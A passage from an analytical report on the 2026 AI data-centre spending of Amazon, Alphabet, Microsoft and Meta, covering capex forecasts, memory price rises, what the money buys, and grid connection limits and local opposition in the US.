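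A total of at least $720 billion therefore looks likely, even if some individual forecasts turn out to be wrong. If all four companies repeated their third-quarter spending in the fourth quarter, the year would come to about $725 billion on Platformonomics' measure, the same as the upper end of the April range. Amazon would then be far above its forecast and the other three below theirs. If Amazon did not slow down and the others reached only the lower ends of their forecasts, the total would be about $747 billion on Amazon's cash measure, above the October range. Late deliveries could reduce the total, as they reduced Microsoft's spending.

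### What the companies have said about 2027

None of the four has published a capital spending figure for calendar 2027. Amazon said in October that it expects "to spend meaningfully more in 2027". Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and that he believed the same would be true in 2027.

Alphabet said in October, "We continue to expect our CapEx to increase significantly in 2027", nearly the same wording as in April. In July it had promised more details "at a later date". At the end of September it had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, which cover equipment, inventory and energy over several years.

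In July, Microsoft said capex for its fiscal year ending in June 2027 "will grow year-over-year given demand signals across our portfolio". This is a weak commitment, because the company could halve its quarterly spending from January and still report a small increase. Its capex in the previous fiscal year was about $145 billion, and its results and forecast for July to December add up to about $97 billion. Microsoft made a stronger statement in October, when it said it expects capex growth to speed up in the first half of 2027 as the delayed capacity arrives. Hood said in July that if demand weakened, the company could slow its purchases of processors, which take less time to obtain than buildings and make up most of the cost.

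Meta told investors in July that its plans were "geared towards maximizing 2026 and 2027 capacity". This is a goal for computing capacity, and Meta's 2026 budget already includes some of the capacity it will use in 2027.

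## What does the money buy, and how much of the increase is higher prices?

Most of the money buys servers. The rest pays for buildings, networks, and power and cooling equipment. Based on the four companies' disclosures, higher component prices, mainly for memory chips, probably account for 15% to 30% of the increase in their spending since 2025. Computing capacity has still grown faster than spending, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

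### The parts of an AI data centre

An AI server contains several kinds of chip. Accelerators perform huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work in running an AI model. Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators called graphics processing units, or GPUs. Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy GPUs and also design their own accelerators, named TPU, Trainium and Maia respectively. Ordinary processors, or CPUs, run general software and send work to the accelerators. Memory chips hold the data, and networking equipment connects the servers.

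Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, an overview by a research group, puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. A gigawatt is one billion watts, the unit in which companies measure the power capacity of their largest sites. The $38 billion divides roughly as follows:

| Part | Cost, $ billion per gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including accelerators, processors and memory | 21 | 55% |
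| Networking | 3 | 8% |
| Electrical equipment | 6 | 16% |
| Cooling | 3 | 8% |
| Building, land and other costs | 5 | 13% |

We can work out the first two rows from the ratios in Epoch AI's description of its model. Servers make up 60% of the $8.5 billion total annual cost, or $5.1 billion. The model multiplies the purchase price of servers by 0.24 to get their annual cost, so the price is about $21 billion. A similar calculation gives about $3 billion for networking, though rounding could change that by a billion or two.

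The other rows divide the remaining $14 billion using percentages from *Terrestrial Data Center Infrastructure Cost*, an unsigned compilation of industry estimates. These rows are less reliable, partly because the percentages are for a standard data centre. AI servers produce more heat in less space, so their buildings need liquid cooling and heavier electrical equipment.

Other estimates of the total vary widely. Epoch AI earlier estimated $44 billion per gigawatt, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Its two estimates have almost the same cost for the building and its equipment, so nearly all the difference is in the hardware. The broker Bernstein estimated about $35 billion per gigawatt, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia gave $50–60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia was basing its figure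 on more expensive future chips.

### What Alphabet and Microsoft report

In each of the first two quarters, Alphabet spent about 60% of its technical infrastructure investment on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment. It gave a split of 65% and 35% for the third quarter, but it grouped networking differently, so servers didn't necessarily take a larger share.

In both the first and second quarters, Microsoft spent roughly two-thirds of its capex on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. The rest went on assets that it expects to use for 15 years or more.

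Servers make up a larger share of what Microsoft buys outright than of its total capex, which includes finance leases. Excluding those leases, Microsoft's capex in the first quarter was $27.2 billion, of which about $21 billion, or 78%, went on short-lived assets. If Microsoft's new accounting policy moves more leases out of capex, the reported share of short-lived assets will tend to rise even if its purchases stay the same.

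### Why memory became expensive

Servers use three main kinds of memory. DRAM holds the data a computer is using and loses it when the power goes off. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of DRAM chips placed beside an accelerator so that data moves between the two much faster. Flash memory, which solid-state drives use to store files, is slower but keeps data without power.

An accelerator sits idle while it waits for data, so designers have been adding more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to each one. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent $52 billion on components for their AI chips in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024. HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

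Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of these component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. With pessimistic assumptions about every component's cost, the later figure could be anywhere from 54% to 73%. Part of the rise comes from more memory in each chip, not higher prices. These shares cover only what the designer pays for parts. The price of a finished Nvidia chip also includes Nvidia's profit, so memory is a smaller share of what a data centre owner pays.

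Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. They also make most of the world's ordinary DRAM, which needs less silicon per gigabyte. When they move production to HBM, they make less memory for everything else. By the second half of 2025, the four chip designers were using nearly all the HBM available.

Ordinary servers added to the shortage. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks, also need CPUs and ordinary DRAM to run software and search databases. In October 2025, the market research company TrendForce forecast in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* that ordinary server DRAM would become more profitable in 2026 than HBM3e, a recent type of HBM. The forecast implies that memory makers had good reason to supply both kinds of data centre memory before phones and PCs.

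A small shortage can raise prices a lot when buyers have no substitute. A server can't run without memory, and a cloud company would rather pay double for it than leave expensive accelerators unused. Pant (2026), in *Forecast*, a report from the research firm Gartner, predicted that a 6.3% shortage would raise DRAM prices by 125% in 2026 and the industry's revenue by 151%. Together those figures imply that the amount of memory sold would grow by only about 12%:

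2.51 ÷ 2.25 = 1.12

New supply takes years to arrive because a manufacturer has to build an extremely clean factory, install specialised machines and adjust the process until enough of the chips work. All three large makers had new factories coming into use by July, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026). But TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) forecasts that the supply of server memory modules will grow by only 15–20% in 2027, more slowly than shipments of server processors. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

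### How much memory prices rose

Large buyers usually negotiate contract prices with memory makers each quarter. The table gives TrendForce's figures for the change from the previous quarter.

| Quarter | Ordinary DRAM | Flash | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | +45–50% | – | Reported |
| January–March 2026 | +90–95% | +55–60% | February forecast |
| July–September 2026 | +13–18% | +10–15% | July forecast |
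| October–December 2026 | +10–15% | +15–20% | Forecast |

The first row comes from Evertiq (2026), an electronics news site. The second comes from TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026), the third from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), and the last from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

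Multiplied together, the three 2026 price increases for ordinary DRAM make it about 2.4 to 2.6 times as expensive at the end of the year as at the end of 2025. The same calculation for flash gives 2.0 to 2.2 times. Both figures are probably too low because they leave out April to June, when memory makers also raised prices.

TrendForce's forecasts were too low when DRAM prices began to rise. In October 2025 it expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise 18–23% that quarter, less than half the increase it later reported. It also raised its forecast of the increase for early 2026 from 55–60% to 90–95%.

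Forecasts for the third quarter differed too. In *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes*, Li (2026) reported that suppliers were signalling increases of around 30%, and more for server memory and drives. TrendForce forecast an increase of 13–18% for server DRAM, and said the average would be lower than suppliers' new quotes because several US cloud companies had signed multi-year agreements that limit price increases. It expected most later increases to fall on buyers without such agreements, and on extra memory that cloud companies bought outside them.

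The large cloud companies may therefore pay less than the contract prices in the table suggest. The agreements don't protect them completely, and HBM prices may now be rising faster than ordinary DRAM prices. Evertiq reports that TrendForce forecasts fourth-quarter price increases of 15–20% for all DRAM, including HBM, and 10–15% for ordinary DRAM alone.

In November, TrendForce forecast that DRAM prices would keep rising in 2027, but more slowly, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). TrendForce's quarterly forecasts add up to an increase of 8% to 31% over the year. Counterpoint, another research company, expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. Neither company forecasts a return to 2025 prices.

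### How much higher prices add to each company's capex

| Company | Disclosed effect of higher prices | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About $25 billion | Part of its April forecast of $190 billion |
| Amazon | About $20 billion | The July rise in its forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion |
| Meta | Most of $10 billion | The April rise in its forecast |
| Alphabet | No figure | – |

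Microsoft's disclosure is the most useful because it covers the full year's forecast. That forecast was 61% above its 2025 capex of about $118 billion. Without the $25 billion, the growth is much slower:

(190 − 25) ÷ 118 = 1.40, an increase of 40%

Higher component prices accounted for $25 billion, or about 35%, of Microsoft's planned $72 billion increase in capital spending. Amy Hood said the higher prices affected short-lived assets more. If they affected only short-lived assets, and those assets were two-thirds of the year's capex, Microsoft would be paying about 25% more for the same servers and related equipment.

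The 40% is only a rough measure of how much more Microsoft planned to buy, partly because Microsoft did not say which earlier prices it was comparing with. If they were from late 2025, after the first large increases, the full effect of higher prices since early 2025 would be more than $25 billion. The estimate also dates from April, and memory prices have risen since.

Amazon and Meta disclosed only how much higher prices had added to an earlier forecast. In the statement that Platformonomics quotes, the only cause Amazon gave for raising its forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion in July was memory. On Amazon's usual cash measure, $220 billion is 71% above its 2025 capex, and $200 billion is 56% above it. But memory prices were already rising quickly when Amazon made the $200 billion forecast in February, so its growth excluding higher prices is probably below 56%.

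If "most" of Meta's April increase means more than half, higher prices added between $5 billion and $10 billion. Alphabet gave no figure, but it buys the same kinds of memory as the others, so it may also have paid higher prices.

The disclosed effects add up to $50–55 billion. The companies' October forecasts, including the leases that Microsoft reclassified in July, were about $325–345 billion above the $410 billion they spent in 2025, so the disclosed effects are around 15% of the increase. This is close to a minimum, because it includes nothing for Alphabet and only part of the effect at Amazon and Meta.

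We can get a higher estimate by assuming that prices affected all four companies as much as they affected Microsoft. The $25 billion was 13% of Microsoft's forecast. Applying 13% to the midpoint of the October total, $745 billion, gives nearly $100 billion, or about 30% of the increase. Without that $100 billion or so, planned spending would be about 58% higher than in 2025, instead of 82%. The estimate could be too high or too low, since the companies buy different chips and have different contracts with suppliers.

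### TrendForce's much higher estimate

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash will take up 47% of major cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. In October, TrendForce forecast that nine US and Chinese companies would spend $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If the 47% applies to that total, about $450 billion of it would go to memory.

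If memory made up 47% of spending at the four companies, and its price rose by the 125% that Pant forecast, higher prices would explain more than half of their increase in capex. This is hard to reconcile with what the companies report. With the same 125% price rise, Microsoft's $25 billion effect would correspond to $45 billion of memory:

45 − (45 ÷ 2.25) = 25

That is 24% of Microsoft's $190 billion forecast, about half of TrendForce's share. A bigger price rise would make the implied share smaller. The calculation is inconclusive because Microsoft may have used a different base for its comparison, or its contracts may have limited the price increases.

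TrendForce's forecast that memory will take 68% of capex in 2027 is harder to believe. It would leave less than a third for data centres, networking, accelerators, processors and everything else, yet Alphabet spent about 40% of its technical infrastructure money on data centres and networking alone in the first half of 2026. TrendForce expected total capex to grow by 50% in 2027, so its memory shares for 2026 and 2027 imply that spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. But Amazon and Alphabet expect to spend significantly more next year, and Epoch AI expects AI chips to use more of the world's advanced processor production.

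TrendForce is probably right that memory's share is rising, and TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Earnings Takeaways Q1 2026* (2026) also says that memory shortages are raising spending plans. But the company disclosures are a better basis for estimating how much price increases have added to the four companies' spending.

### How much computing capacity the money adds

Adjusting a budget for price increases does not show how much computing it buys, because the products also change. Alphabet says its new TPU 8i gives 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation when running AI models. Microsoft says its Maia 200 produces over 30% more tokens per dollar than the newest of the other chips it uses. Tokens are the short pieces of text a language model reads and writes. Both claims come from companies promoting their own chips, and they apply to particular kinds of work.

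If Microsoft bought 40% more equipment and all of it did 30% more per dollar, its new capacity would be 82% larger than the previous year's:

1.40 × 1.30 = 1.82

The real increase could be quite different, because only some of Microsoft's new accelerators are Maia chips and much of its capex goes to buildings, which don't get faster as chips do. Some of those buildings will hold servers that Microsoft buys in later years.

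How much computing power the money buys also depends on the type of accelerator. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts different chips into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit calculations each chip can perform per second compared with Nvidia's H100. These low-precision calculations are common in AI. The next table uses Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates for chips sold in 2024.

| Chip | Estimated price | Computing power, H100 = 1 | Price per H100-equivalent |
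|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |

The table exaggerates the savings from designing chips in-house. The H100's price includes Nvidia's design costs and profit, while the TPU's price is what Google pays its supplier, excluding Google's own design costs. Epoch AI is also least confident in its Trainium figures. A chip's maximum speed is only a rough guide to its performance in use, because that also depends on memory, networking and software. Still, a company that moves work from Nvidia chips to its own can probably add more computing power with the same budget.

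Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The number of chips rose by about 65% from the previous quarter, but their combined computing power doubled to two million H100-equivalents because a larger share were powerful new models.

Across all the large chip designers, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, Epoch AI estimates. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. The four companies' capex was 77% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Comparing the two growth rates gives a rough idea of how far each dollar goes:

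2.5 ÷ 1.77 = 1.41

Each dollar of capex was therefore accompanied by about 40% more new computing power than a year earlier, despite the higher price of memory. The comparison is loose because the chip figures cover buyers worldwide, including AI companies and Chinese firms, while the capex figures cover only four companies and include buildings. Epoch AI also counts chips when suppliers deliver them, which can be months before they are used. Most of its estimates for individual chips could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5.

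Growth in computing power may understate the gain for AI agents, whose work depends heavily on memory. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's total stock of chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. This suggests that some of the extra money spent on memory bought a real improvement. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models. The range is wide, but it suggests that memory supply will affect how many people can use such agents.

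Some of the memory that cloud companies buy isn't adding capacity yet. TrendForce reported in July that a shortage of server processors had slowed assembly, so US cloud companies' stocks of DRAM were growing. TrendForce expected the companies to keep buying because they feared a shortage in 2027. Some buyers are also choosing smaller memory modules to limit costs, so a new server may have less memory than an older one.

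### Who gains from higher prices

Memory makers gain most directly. DRAM revenue rose 29.4% from the third quarter of 2025 to the fourth, according to I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. Micron's DRAM revenue rose 12.4% to $12.0 billion even though it shipped about 4% less memory, because its average price rose about 17%. Micron gained less from the price rise that quarter than its South Korean rivals because it had agreed its prices earlier. Nanya, a smaller Taiwanese maker of older kinds of memory, increased its revenue by 54.7%.

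The gains have also changed the ranking of Asia's companies. According to Epoch AI, Samsung, SK Hynix and the chip manufacturer TSMC were the three most valuable by May 2026, excluding state-owned firms. TSMC makes the processor in most AI chips and joins it to the memory, so its value reflects demand for AI chips more than the price of DRAM.

Large cloud companies are paying more, but their long-term agreements give them an advantage over smaller competitors that must buy at current prices. Phone and PC makers are worse off. Evertiq reports that PC brands are fitting smaller drives in mainstream laptops and that higher memory costs are reducing laptop sales. Higher prices raise Microsoft's costs as a cloud company and also reduce its Windows sales. In April it expected Windows sales to PC makers to fall by a high-teens percentage in the following quarter, and attributed about six points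 of that decline to a smaller PC market as memory costs raised prices.

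## Can the power grid supply the new data centres?

In many parts of the United States, the grid can't connect new data centres as fast as companies can build them. The four companies' 2026 spending plans would pay for roughly 15 to 19 gigawatts of AI data centres at current prices, about three times the capacity that opened worldwide in 2025. Most of their projects still seem to be going ahead, partly because they can afford to reserve equipment early and arrange their own power.

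### From dollars to gigawatts

In June, the electronics manufacturer Foxconn estimated that a data centre built around Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips would cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt, including construction and hardware, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. About $32 billion of that would buy 3,557 racks (cabinets of servers) at about $9.1 million each. The remaining $15 billion or so is close to Epoch AI's figure of $14 billion for everything except the racks, so most of the gap between Foxconn's total and Epoch AI's $38 billion comes from more expensive hardware.

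At those two prices, the April total would buy:

725 ÷ 47 = 15.4 gigawatts

725 ÷ 38 = 19.1 gigawatts

These figures assume that the companies spend every dollar on complete, new AI data centres. Some of the money goes to Amazon's warehouses, to replacing old servers and to buildings that will open in later years, so the true number could be lower. It could also be higher, because a company that rents a building under an operating lease needs capex only for the equipment inside. If the companies spent the whole $725 billion on racks at Foxconn's price, they could fill about 22 gigawatts of data centres.

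Microsoft reported adding one gigawatt of capacity in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of four gigawatts a year. Its April spending forecast of $190 billion would also buy about four gigawatts at Foxconn's price of $47 billion per gigawatt. The match is partly luck, since Microsoft also rents capacity and buys ordinary servers, but it suggests that Foxconn's price is a reasonable one to use.

If 15 gigawatts of data centres ran at an average of 70% of their capacity, they would use 92 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) a year. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, forecasts that the world's data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That is an average increase of 93 terawatt-hours a year, so one year of spending by four companies could account for almost all of one year's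 increase. Other companies are building too, so either the IEA's forecast is too low, or much of the money is going to replacements and to capacity that will open late or run well below its limit. The IEA thinks shortages of equipment and grid connections make faster growth less likely before 2030.

### How a large site gets connected

A developer can't simply plug a one-gigawatt site into the nearest power line. Thomas and Matevosyan (2026), in *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads*, describe seven steps in a complete US connection process:

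1. The developer discusses possible sites with the utility, the local electricity company.
2. It files an application with the site's location, technical design and expected demand, and pays a deposit.
3. The utility checks whether nearby lines could serve the site and looks for obvious obstacles.
4. Engineers simulate the site's effect on the grid, including overloaded lines and unstable voltage, and work out which upgrades it needs.
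5. They design the substation and other connecting equipment in detail.
6. The two sides sign an agreement that sets out the schedule and who pays.
7. They build the data centre, the connection and any upgrades to the wider grid, then test them.

Only a minority of utilities and grid operators have all seven steps. Many still use informal procedures they designed for customers who need less than 50 to 100 megawatts (a megawatt is a thousandth of a gigawatt).

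The site may also need new power lines, transformers (which change the voltage of electricity) and power plants. Getting these in place usually takes longer than building the data centre.

| Project or equipment | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| New data centre | 2–3 years | Thomas and Matevosyan |
| Transformer | 2–3 years from order | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Gas turbine | 5 years from order | *The IEA Weighs in* |
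| The slowest new lines and power plants | 10 years or more | Thomas and Matevosyan |

The figures in *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article, come from the IEA's 2026 report on AI. Waits for a grid connection vary by place and can last up to seven years in some regions, according to *Large Load Reform*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Utilities publish little about how long connections take, so it's hard to tell which step delays projects most often. *Speed to Power*, a Berkeley Lab report (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), identifies the engineering studies as generally the slowest part of the connection process. But Thomas and Matevosyan say a site that has passed its studies may wait years for grid upgrades before it can draw full power. Given the times in the table, building those upgrades is probably the longest wait for sites that need them.

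Speculative applications slow down grid connection studies. Developers who don't know where they can get power soonest sometimes file several applications for one data centre, and the utility has to process them all. In March 2026, the Texas grid operator ERCOT had requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly 88% of it for data centres. The state's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. Texas law now requires large customers to disclose duplicate requests and pay at least $100,000 for a study.

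### How much of the strain comes from data centres?

Data centres use about 4.5% of US electricity, and Berkeley Lab expects their share to reach 9.5–15% by 2030 (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). The lab expects them to account for more than 40% of the growth in US electricity demand over the next five years. They would be the largest new source of demand in many places, but more than half of the national growth could come from other users, such as factories and electric vehicles.

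The clearest official evidence of strain comes from PJM, the largest US grid operator, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which power plants compete for payments for promising to be available in a future year. Customers who agree to cut their use can also take part. Plants receive these payments on top of what they earn from selling electricity.

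In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced that its capacity auction for June 2028 to May 2029 had fallen 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement. PJM sets the requirement so that supply should fall short of demand no more than once in ten years. The previous auction was the first to fall short across the whole region, by about 6,500 megawatts. PJM still expects to have 14.7% more capacity than peak demand, compared with a target of about 20%, so the shortfall doesn't mean that it will have blackouts.

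Capacity cost $325 per megawatt per day, 2.5% less than in the previous auction. Both auctions ended at PJM's price cap, so the price fell only because the cap did. At this price, a one-gigawatt data centre would pay about $119 million a year, not counting its share of the reserve. That is 0.25% of the cost of building the site at Foxconn's price, so high capacity prices do little to discourage data centres.

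PJM attributes most of the growth in its demand forecast to large new users, mainly data centres, according to Power Magazine. Its forecast of peak demand rose by about 2,000 megawatts between the two auctions, while new plants and upgrades added only 525 megawatts. Slow construction of power plants has limited supply. In July 2025, PJM (2025) said it had approved more than 46,000 megawatts of projects that developers had not yet built, and cited permits, supply chains and changing costs. Coal capacity also fell by 2,941 megawatts between the auctions, mainly because plants closed or switched to gas.

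### What happens to household bills?

The capacity that PJM bought in July will cost $16.4 billion at the auction price. *Continued High PJM Prices Show Need to Better Manage Data Center Load*, a statement from the environmental campaign group NRDC, argues that homes and businesses will pay this amount and that it will keep bills high until May 2029. PJM says the total overstates what customers will pay, because some suppliers own power plants or have fixed-price contracts. The total also includes payments to plants that have served the region for decades, so it doesn't measure what data centres cost other people.

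A household that uses two kilowatts at peak times pays about 65 cents a day, or $20 a month, for capacity if its supplier passes on the full auction price. Most of the rest of the bill pays for electricity itself and for power lines, so a rise in the capacity price raises the whole bill by a much smaller percentage. After the July 2025 auction, PJM estimated that some customers' bills would rise by 1.5–5%, according to *PJM's latest capacity auction* (Energy Central).

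Data centres can also lower prices. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so if a region has spare power plants and lines, a large new customer spreads that cost over more electricity. The IEA makes this argument but warns that prices can rise where supply is tight and utilities have to build for a customer whose future demand is uncertain, as is now the case in PJM. If a utility builds lines for a data centre that never opens, other customers may also have to pay for them, unless the contract makes the developer pay.

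### Federal rules and reliability

The US has no single set of rules for connecting data centres. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, to speed up connections for users of more than 20 megawatts. FERC responded in June 2026 by ordering regional grid operators to justify their rules or change them. FERC (2026) suggested a higher threshold of 50 megawatts in its order to PJM, one of those operators.

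FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said the separate orders would withstand legal challenges better than one national rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). They also let each region adapt its rules to its own grid. But developers will still face procedures that vary from region to region, and they can't use the new rules until the operators write them. The orders are unlikely to have much effect on data centres due to open in 2026.

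Data centres can also endanger the grid by disconnecting suddenly. In July 2024, a routine fault in northern Virginia caused 60 data centres to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. The grid lost more than 1,500 megawatts of demand, which took hours to return fully. Operators must keep supply and demand equal at every moment, so a sudden drop in demand can be as dangerous as a surge. Thomas and Matevosyan point out that a 20-megawatt wind farm has to follow national reliability standards, while a one-gigawatt data centre does not. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes those standards, is working on rules for large users this year.

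### Ways around the queue

Foxconn estimates that a one-gigawatt site would spend $1.3 billion a year on electricity, while its hardware would depreciate by about $7.8 billion a year, six times as much. A company could therefore pay double for electricity and still save money if this kept its servers from sitting idle for even a few months. This helps explain why companies are trying expensive alternatives to an ordinary grid connection.

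A developer can build its own gas-fired plant beside the data centre. The IEA calculates that it must build 30–70% more generation than the site uses, to cover generator failures and sudden changes in demand. Developers have proposed about 70 gigawatts of on-site power, almost all in the US, but only 5.6 gigawatts is under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030. Newly ordered turbines take about five years to arrive, so building on site saves little time for a developer that hasn't already reserved one.

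State officials can also hold up a data centre's power supply, as they have at Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the project's problems through public filings. Oracle and its partner, STACK Infrastructure, wanted to run the site on gas turbines, but state officials doubted the turbines would stay below a pollution limit. In April, Oracle replaced them with fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it and emit much less pollution. The fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline, and New Mexico refused to let it cross state land. Oracle said in June that the first capacity would be ready in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who work for the research firm SemiAnalysis, now expect it in 2029.

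**Batteries.** The power demand of AI servers can change by more than half of their maximum within a second. Batteries smooth out these swings and can supply a site for short periods when the grid is under stress. The IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030. Because batteries need recharging, they can supplement a limited grid connection but can't replace it for long.

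Technology companies have signed agreements to buy electricity from small modular reactors, which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. The total covered by these agreements has grown from 25 to 45 gigawatts, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. A contract can help a developer finance a reactor, but the reactor supplies no power until it is built, so these agreements matter mostly for the 2030s.

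Grids need enough capacity for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. A Duke University study found that the US grid could take another 76 gigawatts if large users cut their demand during those hours, according to Energy Connects' *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says*. That is about five times the data-centre capacity that $725 billion would buy at Foxconn's price. The 76 gigawatts is a national total, though, and each site still needs a local line that can carry its power.

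Agreeing to cuts in supply may be the quickest way for many data centres to connect, because they don't have to wait for every grid upgrade. The Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central US, proposed letting large users connect early on these terms, then move to a normal connection within five years. PJM is developing a similar arrangement. During a cut, a data centre could pause less urgent work or run on batteries or generators. Fifty hours of cuts would affect only 0.6% of the year, but a data centre operator whose customers expect constant service might still refuse.

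Meta has agreed to pay the full cost of building and running a power plant that the utility Entergy will dedicate to Meta's data centre. This protects Entergy's other customers from much of the cost, but the plant still needs turbines and permits.

Alphabet bought the developer Intersect, so it can now plan a data centre and its power supply as a single project and doesn't have to compete with other technology companies for Intersect's sites. The purchase also makes Alphabet responsible for construction that it might otherwise have left to a supplier. Owning a developer may help Alphabet order transformers sooner, but it doesn't shorten the wait for delivery.

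### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

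By April, legislators in at least 12 states had also introduced bills to suspend permits for new data centres, and at least four Indiana counties had imposed suspensions. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that these restrictions have had almost no effect on capacity due in 2026. They found no data centres in the four Indiana counties, and less than five megawatts planned in all of Maine. Large companies usually hold land in several places and can move a project if one community rejects it. But this analysis dates from June, five months before the votes. Even if the November measures stop few projects already under construction, they could make it harder to find sites with land, power and local support for later projects.

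### Are half of the projects due in 2026 late?

In February, the research company Sightline Climate predicted that 30–50% of the large data centre capacity due worldwide in 2026 would not open by the end of the year. Sightline Climate (2026) counted at least 16 gigawatts across about 140 projects, with only about 5 gigawatts under construction. Developers had only announced the other 11 gigawatts, and construction typically takes 12 to 18 months. A quarter of the projects had not disclosed a source of power, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*.

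Many news outlets then turned this into a claim that developers had delayed or cancelled half of all US data centres. Knuhtsen and colleagues call that claim misleading, mainly because Sightline counts announcements that were never realistic. For example, APR Energy announced a 400-megawatt campus in June 2025, with the first phase due in early 2026, but it was still looking for a customer and a developer. SemiAnalysis would not have included such a project in its 2026 forecast, so its failure to open would not count as a delay.

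They also say that Sightline has missed a lot of construction. Using satellite images, SemiAnalysis found that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the US, not counting what other developers were building for them.

Sightline's own numbers support this criticism. If 30–50% of the 16 gigawatts is late, between 8 and 11 gigawatts will still open in 2026. But only 5 gigawatts were under construction in February, and projects that take at least 12 months to build can't open by December if they start after that. Sightline should therefore have expected about 70% of the capacity to be late. Its lower forecast makes sense only if it missed some construction or many projects take much less than a year.

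Even if only 8 to 11 of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 open, as Sightline forecasts, the year would set a record. The full 16 gigawatts would be nearly three times what opened in 2025, and 8 gigawatts would still be an increase of at least a third.

SemiAnalysis has its own weaknesses as a source, because it sells a competing forecast and doesn't publish all of its methods. It says its estimate of the capacity that hyperscalers will build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months, but that stability doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. The firm has spotted real delays before, including one at a Texas site that Core Scientific was building for the cloud company CoreWeave.

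More recent evidence is mixed. In September, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reported that shortages of skilled workers and equipment were threatening even projects backed by large technology companies. Goldman Sachs expected only 50–60% of planned capacity to come online as planned. Like Sightline's figure, this estimate depends heavily on which announcements count as plans.

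The four companies probably face more risk in 2026 from the capacity they rent than from the capacity they build. SemiAnalysis revised its forecast for rented data centres by up to 5%, compared with about 1% for those hyperscalers build themselves. Many of the delays it describes involve newer developers with little experience. Microsoft's spending also fell short in the third quarter, partly because suppliers delivered capacity late.

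## Is the spending bringing in revenue?

Revenue is growing quickly at all three companies that rent out computing, and the growth sped up during 2026 as they added capacity. Operating income is also rising at Google Cloud and AWS, but Microsoft doesn't publish a profit figure for Azure. Meta's return is much harder to measure.

### Google Cloud

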